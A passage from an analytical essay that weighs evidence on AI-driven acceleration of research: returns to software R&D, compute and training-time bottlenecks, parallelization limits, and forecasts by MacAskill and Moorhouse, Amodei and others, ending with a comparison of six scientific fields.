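The paper counts are also flawed, because a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models are built on the transformer, which uses connections that let information skip parts of the network. Those connections came largely from work on images. Ho and Whitfill think that counting more outside research, which probably grew more slowly than research at the leading companies, would raise *r*. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if software progress elsewhere produced some of the gains.

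Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they couldn't see whether progress sped up when research effort did. Their fitted equations imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which they consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right even if neither number is.

Even if *r* is right, the error in λ affects how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. They used these averages in their example of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months and nine doublings. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the same acceleration takes about 23 months and 12 doublings. With a λ of 0.5, it takes nearly four years and 24 doublings, which would require software to be about 17 million times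 better. Software might well reach physical limits before then.

### How long *r* could stay above 1

Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because a fixed set of computers can do only so much. Forethought doubts that this limit is close to human ability. People are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Training an AI system to match them will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

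Suppose the best possible software is ten billion times better than the software in use when AI takes over the research, and *r* falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at that limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has improved about 46-fold. If it starts at 1.9, it drops below 1 only after an improvement of more than 50,000-fold. Across the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the acceleration could end fairly early or continue for a very long time.

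*r* could also drop as soon as the stock of computers stops growing. In the past, larger computers kept making new methods worthwhile, and researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new size. Forethought notes that a fixed stock of computers would end the supply of these easy improvements. Historical estimates of *r* would then be too high from the start.

### Why AI must improve in two ways

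All these estimates treat AI progress as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak system can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do.

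In this model, AI can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, or in *efficiency*, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so plentiful code can't fully make up for a shortage of good decisions about which experiments to run.

Research on AI would eventually slow if AI only became cheaper to run or only learned to do more tasks. If AI became a thousand times cheaper to run but never learned to choose experiments, research could go no faster than people could choose them. If it learned to do nearly every task but became no cheaper to run, the same computers would have to spread the same amount of work over more tasks, so the AI workforce would stop growing while the research kept getting harder.

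Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both must be above 1 for acceleration to continue. The *r* for efficiency is easier to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the pace constant.

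Tadepalli measures capability using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

The next step is to estimate how much more research AI can automate as it becomes able to do longer tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and uses METR's task times to estimate how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

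As the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, those tasks hold back the rest much less. In Tadepalli's baseline, halving that share raises the limit on what unlimited AI labour could achieve about sixfold. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This result depends on little evidence about long tasks. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. The tasks also have clearer goals than most real research. The capability return stays above 1 if we either use Tadepalli's lowest estimate for how quickly long tasks become rare or assume that tasks can't substitute for one another at all. If we do both, it falls to about 0.5.

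### Why efficiency data matter most

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, so progress kept accelerating. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and that evidence is poor.

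Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration continues, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress kept accelerating, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The rate is so uncertain because the available measurements use different definitions of efficiency. Tadepalli averages four of them. The most relevant tracks the falling price of getting the same score on a science test from freely available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It implies that running costs fall about 3.2-fold a year, but it covers few models and only about a year and a half. Two others measure the cost of training, and imply yearly gains of about 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition systems.

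The fourth estimate is much lower. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for an efficiency gain of about 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But most of the gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The changes that help equally at every size made AI only about 2.6 times as efficient over that period, or about 9% a year.

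Using only the price data would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.36, while using only Gundlach's size-independent gains would reduce it to about 0.1. The true value is probably between these two, since a company with a fixed stock of computers could still use methods that work best on a large stock, but would lose the extra benefit of making its training runs larger every year. Historical efficiency gains may therefore be partly due to growth in the number of computers.

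### When experiments need computers

Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea for improving AI works until they have trained a model with it, so computing power for experiments is one of the most likely bottlenecks.

This bottleneck is moderate if computing gets a two-thirds weight, a figure taken from OpenAI's budget. Doubling the AI workforce without adding computers would then raise research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this weight divides *r* by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to about 0.32.

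An *r* that low would rule out an explosion, but full automation could still cause a burst of progress. If automation multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold while the computers stayed fixed, and λ were 1, research effort would rise tenfold. Software would then improve about 20-fold in the first year instead of threefold. After about 14 months, the rate of improvement would fall back to today's, and software would be about 25 times better. At today's pace, with staff and computers growing as they do now, that improvement would take nearly three years.

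Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Above 1, a company with enough of one can manage with very little of the other.

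Their two estimates contradict each other. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, which implies that an enormous AI workforce could make up for a shortage of computing power. When they instead measured computing power relative to the size of the most advanced models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

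The results differ because the largest models grew along with the companies' computers. If a company's computing power grows tenfold but the most advanced models also take ten times as much computing power to train, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. More efficient software doesn't help either if developers use the savings to train better models, because a full-size experiment then takes as much computing power as before.

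Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers need full-size experiments. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. But Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. It may be easier to predict how much a known design will improve with more computing power than to predict whether a new design will work.

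*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case between these extremes, with an elasticity of about 0.83, where each input can partly replace the other. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that speed, what now takes a year would take about 12 days. The limit depends heavily on the weight given to computing. It is about 32 times today's pace if labour and computing have equal weights, but less than eight times if computing has a weight of two-thirds.

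A superintelligence might learn more from each experiment than any of these calculations allow for. It could find errors before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and skip ideas that were unlikely to work. If researchers learn little from nine in ten current experiments, and a superintelligence could recognise those in advance, it could learn ten times as much using the same computers. The size of this effect can't be estimated from Whitfill and Wu's data, which describe human researchers.

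### Training runs that take months

Training time could also slow progress, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the third doubling of software takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about 15 days. By the third doubling, software would be doubling in less time than developers need to train a new leading model.

Developers could shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains to save time instead of making models larger. Cutting a three-month run to 15 days requires a sixfold gain, and nine doublings provide about 500-fold. Developers could also keep improving an existing model after its main training, which takes much less time. Training time alone would therefore probably delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

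But developers can't shorten every step indefinitely, so Ord's argument about minimum cycle times applies here too. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, so adding AI researchers would not always help.

### What automation had achieved by late 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were using AI for much of their research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI systems had also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. One automated system had produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though standards for workshops can be lower than for the main conference.

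Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic began to measure the rest. It divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken it over. The share of this work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because Anthropic published only the totals and used its own models for the ratings.

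Despite this rapid rise, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It reported this in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, released in September.

Tadepalli's model offers a plausible explanation. With its baseline numbers, if AI could do 26% of research tasks and people had to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. The maximum increase would be about sixfold at 50% and more than 300-fold at 90%. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes late, as AI takes over the last human tasks. The comparison is rough because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, and Anthropic's ratings measure what Claude did rather than everything it could do.

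Some of the remaining human tasks are hard to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The two cases show that AI can carry out a project competently without producing research that experts accept, though they can't establish a general rule, and newer models may do better. GPT-6 also failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

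In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues asked at what point AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. Chan and colleagues infer from this analysis that the gains from AI had not yet reached that point but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Outsiders can't be certain because companies don't fully disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

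### The case for an explosion

The most prominent recent assessment of all this evidence is by Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several economists, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years and think it could take over all of it.

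They reason partly from the size of the workforce. If the cost of running AI kept falling 3.2-fold a year after full automation, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold in about four years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Research effort could therefore grow by the same factor in the first four years of full automation as it did in those seven decades, even if efficiency gains never sped up.

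But they describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and find no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They also mention a possible shortage of data, since text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but this may not work as well in subjects where feedback is slow or unreliable.

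Chan and colleagues are most confident that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. This relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this growth probably makes *r* look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of computers, though they also list reasons why the true value could be higher, such as improvements after training that most estimates ignore. The effects of diminishing returns and the shortage of computers can't really be separated in this data. The tenfold acceleration in 17 months would happen if AI researchers hardly needed more computers for their experiments, but nobody has yet shown that they could manage without more.

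## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade

A forecast for technology as a whole has to average over fields as different as mathematics and particle physics. The most detailed such forecast is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade, measured at the average pace of the last century. The decade begins soon after "parity", when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. They expect parity within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

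### How fast AI research effort could grow

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort by combining two trends. The price of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year, from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years, and the computing power available to run models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

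They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort would double every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort would double about 80 times as fast.

The figure of 25 may also be too high. According to one of their footnotes, making a model twice as efficient to run takes a fourfold gain in training, counting both extra computing power and better methods. Training gains of tenfold a year would then make models only about 3.2 times as efficient to run each year, the same rate that Chan and colleagues use, and the number of AI researchers would grow eightfold a year.

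But the forecast doesn't depend on the figures of 25 or even 8. In the conservative case, training runs stop growing at parity and there is no software explosion. AI still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running it doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (The text once gives ten billion-fold, which contradicts its table.) The dispute over *r* therefore matters less here than it does for AI research. The conservative case does require a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years, along with the chips and power stations to supply it.

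### How much effort a century of progress takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the standard research equation with a duplication parameter, λ, of 0.75. A hundredfold rise in effort over a year then counts as a speed-up of only 100^0.75, or about 30, because many of the extra researchers repeat one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is a fall in average ability as less talented people join. Copies of one AI system would all be equally able, so a λ of 0.75 may be too pessimistic for AI.

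For the difficulty parameter, β, they use 2.4, which is what Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy imply when λ is 0.75.

To make progress ten times as fast on the first day, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. After that, discoveries get harder ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29. Multiplying the two factors gives about 620, which the paper rounds to 600.

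Effort has to end higher if it rises by the same percentage every year than if it jumps at the start. Solving the equation gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year (the paper gives roughly twofold), or 2,600-fold over the decade. Either figure is far smaller than ten million. On the conservative path, the equation predicts roughly three centuries of progress in ten years.

### Experiments and equipment

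The calculation so far counts only thinking as research effort. To allow for laboratories, machines and manual work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70%, based on the share of American R&D spending that goes on labour, and physical inputs the other 30%. Research effort is then thinking to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow, ten times as much thinking gives five times as much research effort.

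The amount of thinking must now jump 80-fold at first, instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57% a year. The total increase over the decade is about 7,400-fold, which is below the 10,000-fold increase the forecast allows for.

The answer is quite sensitive to λ. The next table gives the total increase in thinking that a century of progress in ten years would take, if effort grows steadily and β changes along with λ to fit the historical record:

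| λ | What ten times the effort counts as | Increase needed, thinking alone | Increase needed, fixed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 850-fold | 15,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 2,600-fold | 74,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 25,000-fold | 2 million-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 30 million-fold | 50 billion-fold |

A ten million-fold increase is enough in the first three rows, even with fixed equipment, but not in the last.

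All these figures depend on the forecast's most important assumption, that more thinking always makes research faster. With a λ of 0.75 and fixed equipment, ten times as much thinking makes research about 3.3 times as fast, whether the number of AI researchers goes from ten to a hundred or from a billion to ten billion. The historical evidence for this covers a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s, during which equipment grew too. The forecast applies the same relationship to a ten-million-fold rise with no growth in equipment.

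The forecast is much lower if AI cannot speed up some parts of research. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific work. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65% faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. If thinking is 70% of research and nothing can replace the physical 30%, unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold. With the same λ and β, the decade would then produce about 19 years of progress instead of a hundred.

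The two assumptions differ in the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment, which is 1 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's version and 0.5 in Amdahl's law. With unlimited thinking and fixed equipment, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if the elasticity is above about 0.8. Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for research as a whole. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI research were 2.58 and about zero.

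One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that total progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for them. The arithmetic is right, but a century of progress made mostly of theorems and software would look very different from their list for 1925 to 2025, which includes penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power. They also concede in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, as American farming did, so its gains count for less in the total.

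Another reply is that researchers who could do far more thinking would get much more from each experiment. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing an experiment and analysing the results, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. The examples from astronomy and drug research partly support this, but nobody knows how large the gain would be.

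The best reply is probably that the amount of equipment would grow. AI systems could design robots and direct people to build the first ones, and the robots could then build factories. In one example, automated factories take two years to copy themselves, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade. If physical inputs to research grew that fast from the start, the decade would bring about 42 years of progress even under Amdahl's law.

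*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) goes further, arguing that difficult research is very unlikely to prevent explosive economic growth, because an economy that can build its own workers could grow very fast with little new technology. But this claim is about output, and a world with a thousand times as many factories of today's design would not have made a century of progress.

### Steps that have to wait for earlier ones

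Even with unlimited equipment, some work has to happen in order. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, explains why this is a particular problem for research. A car company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many cars by repeating what it already does, but a laboratory that repeats the same research learns nothing extra. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

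Standard models leave out this limit. They allow for some duplication, but imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Having to complete steps in order can greatly limit how much extra researchers speed up a project. Suppose each step in a long project has ten options, only one of which works, and testing an option takes one researcher a week. Ten researchers can test all ten options at once, so they complete one step a week. A hundred researchers could test every combination of options for two steps at once and complete two steps a week. A million researchers could complete six steps a week.

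So a million researchers are six times as fast as ten, whereas a λ of 0.75 would make them more than 5,000 times as fast. In 100,000 weeks, the ten would put in as much work as the million do in one week, but they would complete 100,000 steps instead of six. The million can complete six only if they can start the later steps without the earlier results. If each step needs something the previous one produced, such as a trained model or a purified protein, they complete one step a week, just like the ten.

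In this example, speed rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar rule, which they credit to Trammell. They leave out rising difficulty and choose the numbers so that the rule matches a λ of 0.75 today. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast. Since effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade, the ten years would bring about 70 years of progress. With rising difficulty included, at a β of 2.4, they would bring about 35. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under this rule.

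Trammell doesn't think the limit is permanent. He proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or what he calls "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work and combining it again. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the robot factory at once would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

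- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

We can't easily tell from past data which case applies. Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer input, so the other limit would rarely have shown up. His paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, sets out the full model, but many of its parameters have no estimates yet.

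AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can immediately read their code and experiment logs. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

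There is still little direct evidence on parallel AI research. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes automated laboratories that share their papers. Three laboratories working in parallel reached each level of performance sooner than one working alone, but they cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant. A test with three laboratories is not much evidence about how a million would perform. Trammell suggests extending such tests by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

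### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei forecast a similar speed-up in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a few months before MacAskill and Moorhouse, but used a different argument. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then asks what such a system would run short of.

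He calls this a question about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot. Similarly, research with plenty of intelligence may lack data, or have to wait for cells to grow or regulators to decide. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) has since built a formal model around Amodei's phrase.

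Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and then to weaken, as AI systems design better experiments and instruments. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

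His reasons are mostly historical. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He also believes most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. If he is right, Trammell's limit would matter less in biology than in a field where each step builds on the last.

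These are reasonable arguments, but his examples are all successes, and an overlooked discovery is much easier to recognise afterwards. A biologist in 1990 had thousands of odd features of bacteria to choose from.

Amodei rejects a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time and scientists need several rounds of them to learn what they can't deduce. He forecasts a tenfold speed-up because he thinks that is roughly the point at which the obstacles become the main limit on progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also forecast a tenfold speed-up, but they expect research effort to grow enough to overcome the obstacles, so their forecast is more sensitive to the number of AI researchers. For the same reason, Amodei expects AI that improves itself to have less effect on science than many people imagine.

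His predictions include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's disease, doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years, and possibly cutting both cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. The cancer forecast is slightly faster than the trend he bases it on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%.

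It's too early to say whether Amodei was right. The 5 to 10 years in his forecast start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he kept the same definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. By late 2026 AI systems had met one part of that definition by proving theorems that nobody had proved before. Regulators had not yet fully approved any AI-designed drug, but that is not evidence against the forecast, because the 5 to 10 years had probably not started.

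The schedule is still demanding. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the ten years end in 2037, but a drug started in 2027 would normally reach patients in about 2040. Amodei argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and that an excellent drug could get from start to finish in about a year. The length of trials is therefore one of the first things to watch. By contrast, he points out that we might achieve the lifespan forecast in time and not know for decades.

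### More papers and the same progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research effort of this kind would help at all. They begin with what they call the "production-progress paradox". Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by every available measure, progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed.

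Besides the Nobel survey and Bloom and colleagues' data, they cite two studies of scientific papers. Park and colleagues looked for "disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without citing the work that came before. The number of these has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has soared. Staša Milojević counted the different phrases in paper titles as a sign of how many ideas scientists were working on. The variety grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated.

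Both measures have weaknesses. Authors may cite more old papers than they used to, and the disruption measure doesn't count AlphaFold's paper as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor say that progress has clearly fallen relative to effort, but that the change in total progress is less clear.

They blame slow progress on the overproduction of papers. They don't believe that science has run out of easy discoveries, because new tools keep creating new fields, such as genetics and computer science, which have easy discoveries of their own. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when thousands more appear, they fall back on the ones everybody already cites. Chu and Evans found this pattern in large fields, where many new papers made it harder for any of them to join the most cited. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, which discourages slow and risky projects. More papers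 from AI would then do little to speed up progress, because they wouldn't remove these bottlenecks.

This is a good argument about the next few years, when AI writes papers for people to read and people decide what gets published and funded. It is weaker for superintelligence, because an AI system that can read every paper doesn't have to rely on the famous ones. In the research equation, overcrowding would appear as a low λ, which the table above shows could matter a lot. But if λ is low because human attention is limited, it could rise once AI systems do most of the reading.

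They also worry about the quality of research. Even before chatbots, mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. They also fear that accurate predictions could keep bad theories alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre once predicted the movements of planets very well, by adding small circles to the orbits whenever the predictions failed. An AI system trained only to predict might have kept adding circles. But AI systems are also becoming good at finding mistakes, and have found some in published proofs about finite groups.

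### Whether AI narrows research

The largest study of how AI affects scientists' choice of topics supports part of this concern. In the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower.

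The individual benefits are probably exaggerated, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is also small, and much of the data predates chatbots. It probably occurs because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to established topics. A superintelligence that could design its own instruments would have less reason to keep to such topics.

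Language models might also narrow research by making scientists quicker to abandon modest ideas. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a scientist who first looks for an idea and then decides whether to develop it. If AI makes ideas quicker to find, the scientist's time becomes more valuable, so they abandon more of the ideas they find and stop work sooner on those they keep. A scientist who can find another idea in a week has less reason to develop a mediocre one than a scientist who would need a year. Each scientist gets more done, but modest ideas go undeveloped, and some of those might have proved important. This result is theoretical and depends on scientists' time being scarce. With millions of AI researchers, it might be worth developing the modest ideas too.

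### An upper bound on intelligence

In March 2026, Chollet made a different argument from the one in his 2012 essay. He now suggests that intelligence has an upper bound and that people are already fairly close to it. He treats intelligence as a ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since a nearly perfect ball has little room for improvement. Machines would still have faster processing and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get much of that benefit from computers and notes.

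Even an ideal reasoner could extract only so much from a given set of data, so some limit of this kind must exist, but it is doubtful that people are near it. Chess programs showed that human players were nowhere near it. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Asia Times quotes on this question, accept the example of chess but think such cases are rare. For instance, they expect AI to do little better than trained people at predicting elections, because chance decides so much of the outcome. Chess and elections are extreme cases, and most research problems probably lie somewhere between them.

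Even if Chollet is right, the calculation for a century in a decade would mostly hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter than people, so a limit on intelligence would not lower their estimate. It would rule out possible extra progress from smarter researchers, which could be large if numbers are a poor substitute for ability. In 1999, for example, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves with advice from four strong players.

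In an article that Asia Times republished in July 2026, the economist Noah Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously. He notes that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture while daily life and the wider economy had hardly changed. But he thinks AI could transform science without being much smarter than people. Companies can build more AI systems whenever they can afford the chips, while the number of human researchers depends on the birth rate. AI could also learn skills that no single person can explain. For example, the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's chip-printing machines using thousands of small tricks spread across its workforce, and AI with enough sensors might learn similar tricks elsewhere.

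Smith suggests that nature may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or write down but stable enough for technology to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, although nobody can state the rules they follow. He suggests that economies, turbulent air or plasmas might also have such laws. If so, progress in some fields may have slowed because people looked only for laws simple enough to fit in a textbook.

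AlphaFold probably provides the best example so far of a cloud law in natural science, since it predicts how proteins fold without giving biologists a short set of rules. It learned from about $13 billion worth of experiments, and a regularity that involves thousands of variables generally takes far more data to find than a simple one. The possibility of such laws is a good reason to doubt that human science is close to the limit of what anyone could discover, but a superintelligence looking for them would need even more from laboratories and instruments than people do now.

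## What the fields have in common and where they differ

A single forecast for science averages over fields that are short of very different things. This is how the six fields compared in late 2026:

| Field | Measured rise in difficulty | Scarcest input | What AI had changed | What more thinking can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerators | growth in energy fell from tenfold a decade to about 7.5-fold in 35 years | equipment | very little | a tunnel and 15 years of collisions |
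| Telescopes | each magnitude fainter takes 6.3 times the exposure | equipment and data | hundreds of new objects found in old images | light that no instrument has recorded |
| Computer chips | β of about 0.2 | equipment, mainly factories | some layouts and circuits | three months for each test wafer |
| Protein structures and drugs | new drugs per dollar halved every nine years until 2010 | data from patients, and time | nearly all protein shapes predicted, but no AI-designed drug fully approved | the months or years a trial has to last |
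| Mathematics | first-rate contributors grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of mathematicians | thought | hundreds of new results, including solutions to several open Erdős problems | the length of the shortest proof |
| AI research | β of about 1, averaged over three subfields | computing power for experiments | a quarter of development work at Anthropic, but no lasting doubling of the pace | long training runs and full-size experiments |

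The second column can't be used to rank the fields, because its units differ and its entries range from one method of observing (exposure time) to a whole industry (β). Even a perfect ranking by difficulty would be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. Difficulty rose less for chips than for any other field Bloom and colleagues measured, yet superintelligent chip designers would soon have to wait for factories. Returns fell similarly in mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century, but AI has changed mathematics the most.

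### More thought or more equipment

"Discoveries get harder" can mean that the next discovery takes more thought, or that it takes a larger machine or a longer wait. The usual statistics combine the two. Bloom and colleagues, for example, counted spending on test wafers as if it paid for researchers. This sensibly measures what progress costs, but a superintelligence directly supplies only the thought.

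Suppose that in two fields each advance costs twice as much as the last, but one field spends its money on mathematicians and the other on telescopes. Measured research productivity falls equally in both. With a hundred times as much thinking, the mathematicians could reach an advance six or seven steps further on. The astronomers would get better designs and learn more from their old images, but would still have to pay for the next telescope.

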